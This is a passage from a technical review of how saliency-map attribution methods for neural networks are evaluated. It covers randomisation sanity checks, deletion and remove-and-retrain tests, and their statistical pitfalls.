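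A simple case shows why the signed and unsigned measures disagree. Let the entries of $u$ and $v$ be independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The products $x_i u_i$ and $x_i v_i$ have independent signs, so across many pixels the correlation between the two maps is close to zero. But their sizes, $|x_i||u_i|$ and $|x_i||v_i|$, share the factor $|x_i|$. Suppose a fifth of the pixels are white ($x_i = 1$) and the rest are black ($x_i = 0$). Every black pixel then scores zero in both maps, and the ordinary correlation between the sizes is

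$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8 \times 2/\pi}{0.2 - 0.2^2 \times 2/\pi} \approx 0.58$$

where $2/\pi$ is the square of the average size of a standard Gaussian draw. Two maps made of pure noise can thus have a correlation of 0.58 simply because both contain the same picture.

The same thing happens in a linear model, $f(x) = w \cdot x$. The gradient map is $w$, so after randomisation it is an image of white noise. The Integrated Gradients map is a noisy copy of the input. Adebayo and colleagues' derivation of this second result contains a slip. They print $(x - \bar{x}) \odot w/2$ as the Integrated Gradients score, where $\bar{x}$ is the baseline and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The factor of one half comes from integrating $w\alpha$ along the path, but the gradient of a linear function is $w$ at every point of the path, so the correct calculation is

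$$(x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 w \, d\alpha = (x - \bar{x}) \odot w$$

These scores add up to $w \cdot x - w \cdot \bar{x} = f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, as completeness requires. The scores in the printed version add up to only half of this difference. The error does not affect the argument, because halving every score changes neither the ranking of the pixels nor the normalised picture.

It is debatable whether the visible input counts against these methods. In the linear model, pixel $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$ to the output even when the weights are random, so a black pixel contributes nothing. The test shows that a viewer can't use the visible outline of a bird as evidence that the network has learned to recognise birds.

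### Edges from an untrained filter

Multiplication by the input cannot explain why some maps that don't use it still look like drawings of the object. Adebayo and colleagues looked for the reason in the convolution itself. Their model has one filter $w$ of 3 by 3 weights, followed by a ReLU $\sigma$, and the output is the sum over all positions:

$$l(x) = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} \sigma\big((w * x)_{ij}\big), \qquad (w * x)_{pq} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} w_{km}\, x_{p-k,\,q-m}$$

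Away from the border, each pixel $x_{ij}$ affects exactly nine filter outputs, those at the positions $(i+k, j+m)$, and it enters each of them with the weight $w_{km}$. The slope of the ReLU is 1 where the filter output is positive and 0 where it is negative. Write $a_{pq}$ for this on/off value at position $(p,q)$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\, w_{km}$$

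The pixel's brightness appears on the right-hand side only through the nine on/off values. The gradient map can therefore take at most $2^9 = 512$ different values, however many shades the image contains. In a uniform region, the nine positions are all on or all off, and every pixel gets the same score. Where brightness changes sharply, some positions switch off while their neighbours stay on, and the score changes.

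A single row of pixels is enough to see this. Take a filter with the weights $(-1, 3, -1)$ and a row that jumps from a brightness of 1 to a brightness of 10, with the same values continuing on both sides:

| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter output | 1 | 1 | −8 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| On (1) or off (0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

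The gradient is 1 everywhere except next to the jump between the dark and bright regions. The filter is untrained, and random weights would usually produce a similar effect. Adebayo and colleagues only suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many layers.

They therefore compared attribution maps with the output of an edge detector, a classical image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses neither a model nor training data, so it would fail both randomisation tests completely. Its output still looked strikingly like some attribution maps of Inception v3. The most similar maps came from Guided Backpropagation and its variants, whose maps had barely changed under randomisation. They also blacked out everything in an image except its edges and recomputed the maps, which still looked much the same.

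The comparison with an edge detector matters because edges usually coincide with the object. An edge detector would outline a bird whatever the label, but a reader who sees that outline beside the label "junco" can easily conclude that the network used the bird to classify the image. The resemblance alone does not discredit a map, since a trained classifier may well rely on outlines. The randomisation tests provide the missing evidence by showing that the outlines remain even when randomising the weights or training labels has removed the classifier's knowledge of the classes.

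An explanation that does not depend on the network's weights may still contain information about its architecture. Adebayo and colleagues point to earlier work in which convolutional networks that started with random weights and were fitted to a single image could remove noise from it or fill in missing parts. They would accept such an explanation only for tasks where knowing the architecture is enough.

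### Object detectors and newer models

The 2018 results came from classifiers. Object detectors also output a box around each object, so attribution maps can be computed for each box coordinate as well as for the class. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues ran the parameter test on three detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023). They tested Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each. Besides measuring SSIM, they inspected the maps and scored them out of 7 on six visual criteria, such as whether the randomised detector's map looked like the output of an edge detector or showed artefacts.

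All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1. Guided Backpropagation scored low mainly because a checkerboard pattern in its maps kept SSIM high when the weights were random. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that whether a method passes depends more on the detector than on the method.

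Their own account of EfficientDet-D0 suggests a different reading, at least for Guided Backpropagation. The method differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the two methods are identical on that model, and the 2018 results would predict that Guided Backpropagation passes the test there, as it did.

The study by Padmanabhan and colleagues is also too small and inconsistent to support firm conclusions. They used 15 images, and they state in one place that every method passes the parameter test and in another that Faster R-CNN fails it. For the label test, they trained an SSD detector on pictures of marine debris with random class labels and noisy boxes, and found that no method failed. They report that EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests, but they ran the label test only on SSD.

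The parameter test has since become routine. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes it and can randomise layers from the top down, from the bottom up or one at a time (*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, 2025). Recent results for methods related to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) resemble those of 2018. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) repeated the cascading test on two convolutional classifiers and on ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. On VGG-16, after every layer had been randomised, maps from the basic LRP rule still had an absolute rank correlation of 0.341 and a histogram correlation of 0.457 with the originals. This is unsurprising because the basic rule is close to gradient times input in such networks. On ViT-B/16 the highest figure was 0.454, for an LRP-type map that the paper itself introduces.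 *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) proposes another LRP variant and reports that after the last three layers of VGG-16 were re-initialised, only SSIM showed a change in the maps.

Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did better in a weather model. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) explained the forecasts of a network that passes information along a graph of points on the globe. They randomised all the weights at once, using five random seeds, and examined 50 randomly chosen forecasts and 50 of the worst ones. They also made comparisons that the 2018 study lacked. The trained model's maps resembled the random models' maps less than the random models' maps resembled one another, and the trained model's maps had almost no spatial correlation with the input.

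Lucatelli and colleagues contrast this with the poor reputation of Integrated Gradients on the test, but the two findings conflict less than they seem. Both methods produce signed scores, and the signed correlation also dropped to zero in 2018. The weather inputs also have no equivalent of a black background around one bright object. When Lucatelli and colleagues summed the absolute scores for each weather variable, the ranking partly followed the size of the inputs.

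### A method designed to pass

With gradient times input, the input image can dominate the map for every class. One remedy is to remove whatever the maps for different classes have in common. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) started from a digit classifier's maps for an image of a 3. The 3 was clearly visible in the map for every class, including "5" and "7", and many pixels had positive scores in several maps.

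Competitive Gradient times Input (CGI) computes a map of pixel scores for every class, then compares the classes at each pixel. It keeps a positive score for the chosen class only if no other class gives that pixel a higher score, and a negative score only if no other class gives it a lower one. It sets all other pixels to zero.

Comparing scores across classes makes sense only if they are on the same scale, and Gupta and Arora rely on completeness for this. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number $\lambda$ multiplies the output by the same number, so $f(\lambda x) = \lambda f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\lambda$ and setting $\lambda = 1$ gives

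$$x \cdot \nabla f(x) = f(x)$$

The left-hand side is the sum of all the gradient-times-input scores, so the scores for each class add up to that class's logit. Real networks have biases, but for a randomly chosen image on VGG-19, a classifier similar to VGG-16, the sums still rose roughly in line with the logits.

In a randomised network with $k$ classes, every class is equally likely to win a pixel, so Gupta and Arora estimate that a pixel goes blank with probability $1 - 1/k$. Since a class can win with either the highest positive score or the lowest negative one, $1 - 2/k$ is more accurate if the scores are independent and symmetric around zero. Either way, nearly the whole map disappears when there are 1,000 classes. In a trained network, the predicted class often has a logit two to four times as high as the others, so it has more positive score to spread over the pixels and wins more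 of them. Each class's scores also tend to be concentrated on a small share of the pixels. If each class's scores cover a fifth of the image, two classes would overlap on only about 4 per cent of it.

The experimental results fit this argument. On VGG-19, the CGI map of a bird became almost blank when any layer was randomised, even if only the last, while the gradient-times-input map still showed the bird. Applying the same competition to LRP on VGG-16 removed much, but not all, of the bird's outline. In a network that had memorised shuffled MNIST labels to more than 98 per cent accuracy, the digit vanished from the CGI map but not from the gradient-times-input map.

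CGI passes both tests because competition between many equally matched classes removes almost every pixel from the map. Passing doesn't show that a trained network relied on the pixels CGI keeps. Gupta and Arora compared CGI with gradient times input on trained networks only by looking at the maps, which they found to be of similar quality. The randomisation tests had already called that kind of evidence into question. Gupta and Arora also noted that randomising a layer or training on corrupted labels is a drastic change, and called for subtler checks.

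## What the randomisation tests can and cannot show

Critics objected to the parameter randomisation test before its best-known version appeared. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a 2018 workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, reported that networks with random weights produce explanations much like those of trained networks. Two of the three inventors of Integrated Gradients soon published a reply. Later critics questioned the choice of task, the similarity measures and the order in which the test randomises the layers. None of these critics disputes that an explanation of a network should depend on its weights, but they disagree about what a high or low similarity score shows.

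### Signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note about*, examined one method on one dataset, Integrated Gradients on MNIST. The workshop paper had taken absolute values of the scores and found rank correlations close to 1 between the maps of trained and randomised networks. Sundararajan and Taly traced this to the black pixels, which make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline they all score zero, so they tie for last place in both rankings. If a share $p$ of the pixels is not black, and their scores in the two maps are unrelated, the rank correlation between the whole maps is still

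$$\frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p) + p^2}$$

which is 0.98 for $p = 0.2$.

When they compared only the pixels that were not black, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. Even this remaining correlation is not evidence about the network, because multiplying the images by two unrelated random vectors gave 0.42. When they kept the signs of the scores, the correlation over all pixels fell to zero. When they plotted positive and negative scores separately, parts of a figure 8 visibly switched sign as the randomisation progressed.

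Sundararajan and Taly claimed only that the experiment had not shown Integrated Gradients to be untrustworthy, not that the method is trustworthy. Adebayo and colleagues responded in their later paper by also reporting signed correlations. Whether Integrated Gradients passes therefore depends partly on how the user displays its attributions, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that this display needed more work. Sarpong and Commey trace failures of sanity checks to the assumptions built into each method, in this case the black baseline.

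### The choice of task

The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so a correct saliency map of a trained classifier marks the digit, and a map of an untrained network may well mark it too. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that the two maps can then agree even if the saliency method does depend on the model. The task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the test uses. They suspected a similar problem with ImageNet, where many photographs show one centred object.

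They therefore built tasks for which the correct map should look different from an untrained network's map. For one task, they deleted half of the digit in about half of the MNIST images and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. For another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each image, then trained one network to recognise the digit and a second to recognise the added shape, if any. They also paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only the one that belonged to a fixed group of five classes. In every case, the Guided Backpropagation maps of the trained and random networks clearly differed. On the tasks with two objects, the trained network's map marked the object that determined the label. The plain gradient did equally well, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer it to Guided Backpropagation on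 the basis of these tests.

Guided Backpropagation evidently depends on the weights to some extent. But the evidence consists of example images judged by eye, and it does not show that the maps depend on the class being explained. Yona and Greenfeld compared maps from different networks but did not compare maps for two classes from the same network. A network trained to ignore baboons may learn filters that respond to them only weakly, and Guided Backpropagation would then leave out the baboon whichever class the user chose. That would be consistent with both their pictures and the finding of Nie and colleagues that the maps reflect the trained filters but hardly depend on the class.

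In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) asked whether the results carry over to text. They compared the Inception image classifier with BERT, a 2018 language model they had further trained to recognise positive and negative film reviews. They ran Integrated Gradients with and without its final multiplication by the input. On images, leaving out the multiplication roughly halved the SSIM between original and randomised maps. On text, the median cosine similarity between them was close to zero either way. BERT represents each token as a long list of numbers, and a token's score is the sum of those numbers' scores, so any trace of the input probably cancels out.

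Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded that attributions are more sensitive to randomisation in text than in images, but they based this on comparing SSIM for images with cosine similarity for text. They also calculated rank correlations for both, and the typical value was close to zero for images too, so the apparent difference may come from the choice of measure.

They also found that random weights made the image classifier's output much less smooth. Over ten images, an error measure that generalises completeness rose from about 3 to more than 12 million partway through the randomisation. Part of the change in an Integrated Gradients map may therefore come from a poor numerical approximation of the path integral rather than from the loss of what the network had learned.

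### Why noise scores well

Researchers also use the similarity scores to rank methods, counting lower similarity as better. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that these rankings disagree with those from occlusion tests, which cover the regions a map marks as important and measure how far the class score falls. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients at occlusion, but did worse under randomisation. Binder and several of his co-authors had helped to develop LRP, so they were defending their own method, as Sundararajan and Taly had been, but their main argument is a short piece of mathematics that anyone can check.

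It starts from the formula for SSIM. For the same patch in two maps $A$ and $B$,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\, m_A m_B + k_1}{m_A^2 + m_B^2 + k_1} \times \frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B) + k_2}{v_A + v_B + k_2}$$

where $m$ stands for a mean, $v$ for a variance and $\mathrm{cov}(A,B)$ for the covariance of the two patches. The small constants are $k_1$ and $k_2$. Binder and colleagues proved that if the means and variances are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the absolute value of SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. It is then at most

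$$\frac{k_2}{v_A + v_B + k_2}$$

For maps scaled between 0 and 1, $k_2$ is usually 0.0009. If each patch has a variance of 0.05, the bound is below 0.01.

Two independent draws of random noise have zero covariance, so a method that drew new noise every time, regardless of the network, would get an almost perfect score. Binder and colleagues show that rank correlation and mean squared error have the same flaw. For the squared error, they scale each map so that its average squared score is 1. The expected error between two unrelated maps with means near zero is then about 2, and the measured values for the gradient and Integrated Gradients were close to 2. Noise and a noise-free method whose maps changed completely with the weights would both produce this value, so the score can't be used to distinguish them. Earlier work had found that the gradients of deep ReLU networks statistically resemble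 noise, so part of their advantage in the test may be unrelated to faithfulness.

The randomisation tests still conflict with other measures. In the VGG-16 comparison in *Hidden Monotonicity*, Guided Backpropagation was the best existing method at placing the highest-scoring pixel on the object. It also beat Integrated Gradients when the evaluators deleted pixels in order of score, although they had selected the best layer for Guided Backpropagation and not for Integrated Gradients.

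### What the lower layers preserve

The cascading test randomises a network from the top down, so for most of the test the lower layers are still trained. Binder and colleagues write such a network as

$$f(x) = g(\phi(x), \theta_R)$$

where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the upper part with random weights $\theta_R$. If $\phi$ does not respond to some pixel, then $f$ cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ does. A faithful map must give that pixel a low score both before and after the randomisation, and this alone makes the two maps somewhat similar.

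In one experiment, VGG-16 was randomised above layer 12 with five different seeds. In the LRP maps, the surface of a lake, the grass and bare skin had little relevance before and after randomisation, while the outline of a fish and the details of a hat stayed visible. An LRP map of the activations at layer 12, computed without the upper layers, already showed much the same pattern.

Strong activations also tend to survive. Suppose that every activation in one group is at least $K$ times as large as every activation in another, and that the next layer multiplies them by random weights with mean zero. Let $n_L$ be the number of large activations and $n_S$ the number of small ones. When the large group's total contribution to a neuron is positive, the probability that the small group's total matches it is at most

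$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(K\sqrt{\frac{n_L}{n_S}}\right)$$

If the large activations are ten times the size of the small ones, and there are four times as many small ones, this comes to about 6 per cent. The regions that activate the trained layers most will therefore usually dominate the map, even when all the layers above them are random. The proof covers a single neuron, and for whole networks Binder and colleagues rely on maps that look consistent with it.

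Some architectures preserve even more after randomisation. ResNet-34, an image classifier, has skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer and add it to the output. After Binder and colleagues randomised one late convolutional layer, the scores of the 1,000 classes were still clearly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map hardly changed, because most of the relevance had passed through the skip connection. Since the network's output had changed only in part, a completely different map would have misrepresented the network.

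These arguments explain why a good method's maps may stay somewhat similar while part of the network is still trained. They do not apply to a method whose maps stay the same when no trained weights remain, as Adebayo and colleagues found for Guided Backpropagation. Binder and colleagues accept that the test can show whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, but they object to using the score to choose between two methods that pass.

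### Two attempts at repair

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two new versions of the test and added both to Quantus. One of these, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), reduces noise by averaging every method's explanations over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained and randomised networks. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, so no trained lower layers remain to pass on their features.

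As expected, the smoothing raised the SSIM of the gradient and SmoothGrad considerably and barely changed that of Guided Backpropagation. But the largest gap between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes accounts for roughly a tenth of the gap. Hedström and colleagues concede that noise is arguably a real property of a method, and that removing it first may make the explanations look better than the ones users will see.

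Efficient MPRT does without similarity measures. It sorts the scores of a map into bins, calculates the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, and reports the relative increase after every weight has become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the map for the trained network and $\hat{e}$ the map for the random one. The idea is that a random network gives less orderly outputs, so a faithful map of it should also be less orderly. This version ranked Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. It also gave purely random maps lower scores than the original test did, though in some settings random maps still scored slightly higher than GradCAM, SmoothGrad or basic LRP.

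Efficient MPRT has its own weakness, because a histogram does not record where the scores are. The maps (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 3) have the same entropy. If randomisation moved every score to a different pixel, the test would measure no change, even though the explanation would highlight different parts of the image. The new ranking of Guided Backpropagation is therefore weak evidence that the old one was wrong.

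Hedström and colleagues then measured how reliable the tests were. They made slight and severe changes to the inputs and the weights, and checked whether each test's scores and rankings stayed stable under the slight changes and shifted under the severe ones. A perfectly reliable test would get a reliability score of 1. A new version had the highest reliability score in all 16 combinations of dataset, network and group of methods, but each new version beat the original in only 12. The original's reliability score ranged from 0.52 to 0.69, and no version exceeded 0.74. Many of the differences were small compared with their variation between runs.

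### Reading a test result

A map that stays the same after every weight is randomised can't support a claim about what the network learned, but it is hard to decide how similar two maps must be to count as the same. Hedström and colleagues report that all the methods they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree and so passed the yes-or-no form of the test. That form is very easy to pass, since almost any calculation that uses the weights will change a little. It is better to compare two networks with different random weights, as Lucatelli and colleagues did for their weather model, because this shows how much similarity comes from the input and the architecture alone. For Integrated Gradients on MNIST, a correlation of 0.4 looks suspicious if the baseline is assumed to be zero, but random vectors produce a correlation of 0.42.

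Similarity between maps before and after partial randomisation must be interpreted more cautiously, because a faithful map may have to stay somewhat similar. One can instead check whether the network's outputs have changed. If they still correlate with the original outputs, as in ResNet-34, a similar map is no reason to reject the method.

Passing a randomisation test shows that a map depends on the network's learned weights, but a map can depend on every weight and still mark the wrong regions. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* concludes only that its maps depend on the learned weights, because they lost their structure as soon as the first layer was randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes further than its evidence allows, suggesting that the regions highlighted for its image classifier "are indeed what the model sees" because the maps from before and after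 randomisation had low correlations.

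## Deleting inputs and planting known features

There are two main ways to check whether the pixels that a map marks matter to a network. One is to delete those pixels and see how the output changes. The other is to build a dataset in which the network has to use pixels chosen in advance.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes pixels from an image in order of their scores, highest first, usually by painting them a constant colour, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map of scores is right, the probability should drop sharply, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is good. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed both measures because people can judge whether a map looks right, but not whether it shows the true cause of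 a decision.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on the deletion test, while maps that spread their scores do better on the insertion test because they also cover pixels with secondary information, which the test then restores. The paper's own method did best at deletion, and RISE did best at insertion. The paper recommends deletion because insertion starts from a black image, which is very different from the image being explained.

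But deletion also soon produces images unlike any the network saw in training. When half of a photograph's pixels are painted grey, the predicted probability may fall because the image is strange, not because the missing pixels mattered.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They painted over a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 classifier fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent. New networks trained on photographs with the same share of pixels missing reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects was still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

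### Deletion scores that disagree

Even without this problem, a deletion score depends on details that few readers would think to check. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, studied a common version, the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=1}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

Here $f(x^{(k)})$ is the probability of the predicted class after $k$ deletions, and the angle brackets stand for an average over images. A large value is good if the highest-scoring pixels are deleted first, and a small value is good if the lowest-scoring pixels are deleted first.

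Researchers trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and deleted up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels in each test image to compare four attribution methods and an edge detector. When they deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, gradient times input did best if they replaced the pixels with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP did best if they used random colours. When they deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first, the ranking reversed, with the edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition doing best and gradient times input coming last.

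An edge detector contains no information about the network, so it should not rank first in a test of faithfulness. It ranks first because it gives low scores to large areas of uniform colour, and repainting those areas in another uniform colour removes little information that the network could use.

Tomsett and colleagues also asked whether a test ranks the methods in the same order on every image. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when the rankings always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Values below 0.65 often count as unreliable. The highest value they found was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 when they left out the edge detector. A method that scores best on average may therefore score badly on a particular image.

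Across images, the scores for the two deletion orders correlated at between 0.11 and 0.77, depending on the attribution method. The correlations should be negative, because a high score is good for one order and a low score is good for the other. They are probably positive because some images are easier to disrupt than others, whichever pixels one removes. Tomsett and colleagues tested one network on one dataset, and present their results as proof that the scores can be unreliable, not that they always are. Sarpong and Commey also note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

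### Deleting and retraining

Hooker and colleagues dealt with the strangeness of the altered images by retraining the network. Their procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR), computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the results. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the map was at finding informative pixels. They used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), removed 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels, and trained five networks for each setting. As controls, they removed pixels at random or in the order given by an edge detector.

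The accuracies with 90 per cent of the pixels removed were as follows.

| Order of removal | Birdsnap | Food 101 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 | 76.68 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 44.33 | 69.58 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 | 66.75 |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 | 68.20 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 59.76 | 75.69 | 70.38 |
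| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 | 10.41 |

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal, and ordinary SmoothGrad did not help. On Birdsnap, with 90 per cent of the pixels removed, the retrained networks still reached 65.02 per cent accuracy, almost as high as with intact images. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy map before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the noisy maps instead of their mean.

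Hooker and colleagues write that the three basic methods perform worse than chance at every level of removal, but their full results contain exceptions. At 10 per cent removal, Guided Backpropagation was slightly better than chance on all three datasets.

A more important qualification is that the basic rankings ran from the most positive score to the most negative, so pixels with large negative scores were removed last, however much they mattered. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores first, so that only their size counted, all three methods did slightly better than chance. Simonyan and colleagues had taken absolute values when they introduced gradient maps, so the table's gradient row is unfair to their method. Even with squared scores, the gradient barely beat chance, which is a poor result for a method that passes the randomisation tests. Binder and colleagues found a similar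 disagreement between randomisation and occlusion tests.

*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) later reported similar results on CIFAR-10. Retrained networks lost no accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or a version of SHAP had been removed. GradCAM was among the best methods in these tests, as it had been in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019).

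### Which model does ROAR test?

Retraining produces a different network from the one the map was supposed to explain. Hooker and colleagues argue that if the new network's accuracy falls, the deleted pixels were very probably also informative to the original. If accuracy does not fall, the original may have ignored those pixels, or other pixels may carry the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as a measure of how well a method finds a dataset's key features, more than a test of one particular model.

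An artificial example that Hooker and colleagues use in favour of ROAR shows why this matters. Each input is a list of 16 numbers,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10}$$

and the label depends only on whether $z$ is positive. The vector $a$ is non-zero in four places, so only four of the numbers contain any signal. They ranked the other 12 as most important, which they regard as the worst possible ranking, and deleted them in that order. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it did not fall until all 12 had gone.

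But the noise $\eta$ runs through all 16 numbers and is about ten times as strong as the signal. A least-squares model gives weight to the 12 signal-free numbers to cancel that noise, so they are suppressor variables like those Wilming and colleagues studied. Deleting them harms the original model, so deletion without retraining correctly shows that this model relies on them. A retrained model loses nothing because it can cancel the noise by comparing the four remaining numbers with one another, so ROAR correctly shows that the signal can be recovered without the other 12.

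### A reward for blur

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels scattered over the image. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo tested whether the shape of the deleted area could produce good scores by itself. They used CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, and deleted either random pixels or one randomly placed rectangle. With half of each image deleted, the retrained networks reached 71 per cent accuracy for random pixels and 28 per cent for the rectangle. With 90 per cent deleted, they reached 62 and 5 per cent. A rectangle can remove the whole bird, whereas scattered deletions leave most of the picture recoverable because neighbouring pixels look alike.

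Next, they blurred the maps of several attribution methods before deleting any pixels. Blurring with a Gaussian filter lowered the retrained accuracy, and so improved the ROAR score, in 76 of 81 comparisons. Giving each pixel the highest score in its immediate neighbourhood did so in 74. ROAD, a variant of ROAR designed to reduce how much information the shape of the deleted area reveals, was no less sensitive to blurring. GradCAM was the exception, probably because its maps are already coarse. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had also found that smoothing brought its method's score level with GradCAM's.

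Song and colleagues use a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality, to explain why this is worrying. Let $A$ be the map, $k(A)$ the blurred map, $X$ the image, and $Z$ everything about the network and the attribution method. Then

$$I(Z; k(A) \mid X) \le I(Z; A \mid X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Blurring can't add information about the network, so a better score after blurring is not evidence of a more informative map.

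In an extreme case, processing a map removes all its information about the model. Suppose an image has two pixels and its label equals the first, and a map marks one pixel or the other depending on the model. If processing makes the map always mark the first pixel, the map no longer depends on the model. But deleting that pixel removes all information about the label, so the processed map gets a perfect ROAR score.

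However, the inequality alone doesn't show that the blurred maps are worse. Averaging several noisy measurements of a length also discards information but usually gives a better estimate, and a blurred map might likewise give a better idea of which region matters. The random rectangles are stronger evidence against ROAR because they score very well despite containing no information about the network.

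Song and colleagues tested only ResNets on images, but researchers still use ROAR on newer designs. In 2025, Hong and colleagues used it to evaluate a method for vision transformers. For text, the ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues (2020) measures how far a prediction falls when the marked words are removed, and how far it falls when only those words remain. A sentence with missing words can be as unusual an input for a language model as a half-grey photograph is for an image classifier. The advantage that blurring gives on images may not carry over to text, since neighbouring words are not near-copies of each other. Song and colleagues say only that the biases could take a different form in text.

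### Gradients that mark the wrong block

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, trained one network on images reduced to the pixels with the largest gradients, and another on images reduced to the same number of pixels with the smallest gradients. Their measure, DiffROAR, is the first network's accuracy minus the second's. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the supposedly unimportant pixels were more useful.

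The difference was positive for a small fully connected network on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. On Fashion MNIST, ranking pixels by gradient was no better than ranking them at random. For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the images kept less than 40 per cent of their pixels. The gradient's sign cannot explain this result, because the ranking used only the gradient's size.

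Hooker and colleagues also trained networks on images that kept only the top 10 per cent of pixels, which allows a similar comparison. On Birdsnap, networks trained on the top tenth were more accurate than those trained on the bottom tenth by 1.4 percentage points for the gradient, 2.3 for Integrated Gradients and 2.8 for Guided Backpropagation. For SmoothGrad-Squared the gap was 43 points (55.32 against 12.40). The shape of the deleted area can hardly explain such a large gap by itself, so SmoothGrad-Squared seems to find informative pixels. It is less certain that it gets this information from the network, because a fixed mask over the centre of every photograph, where the bird usually is, would probably also produce a gap.

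To find out why gradients fail, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the part of each image that determines the class is known. Each image has two blocks stacked in random order. One is a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other is a square patch that is the same for both classes. The networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy, and blanking out the patch changed almost none of their predictions. Yet their gradient maps highlighted both the digit and the patch. When the digit was always in the top block, the maps highlighted only the digit.

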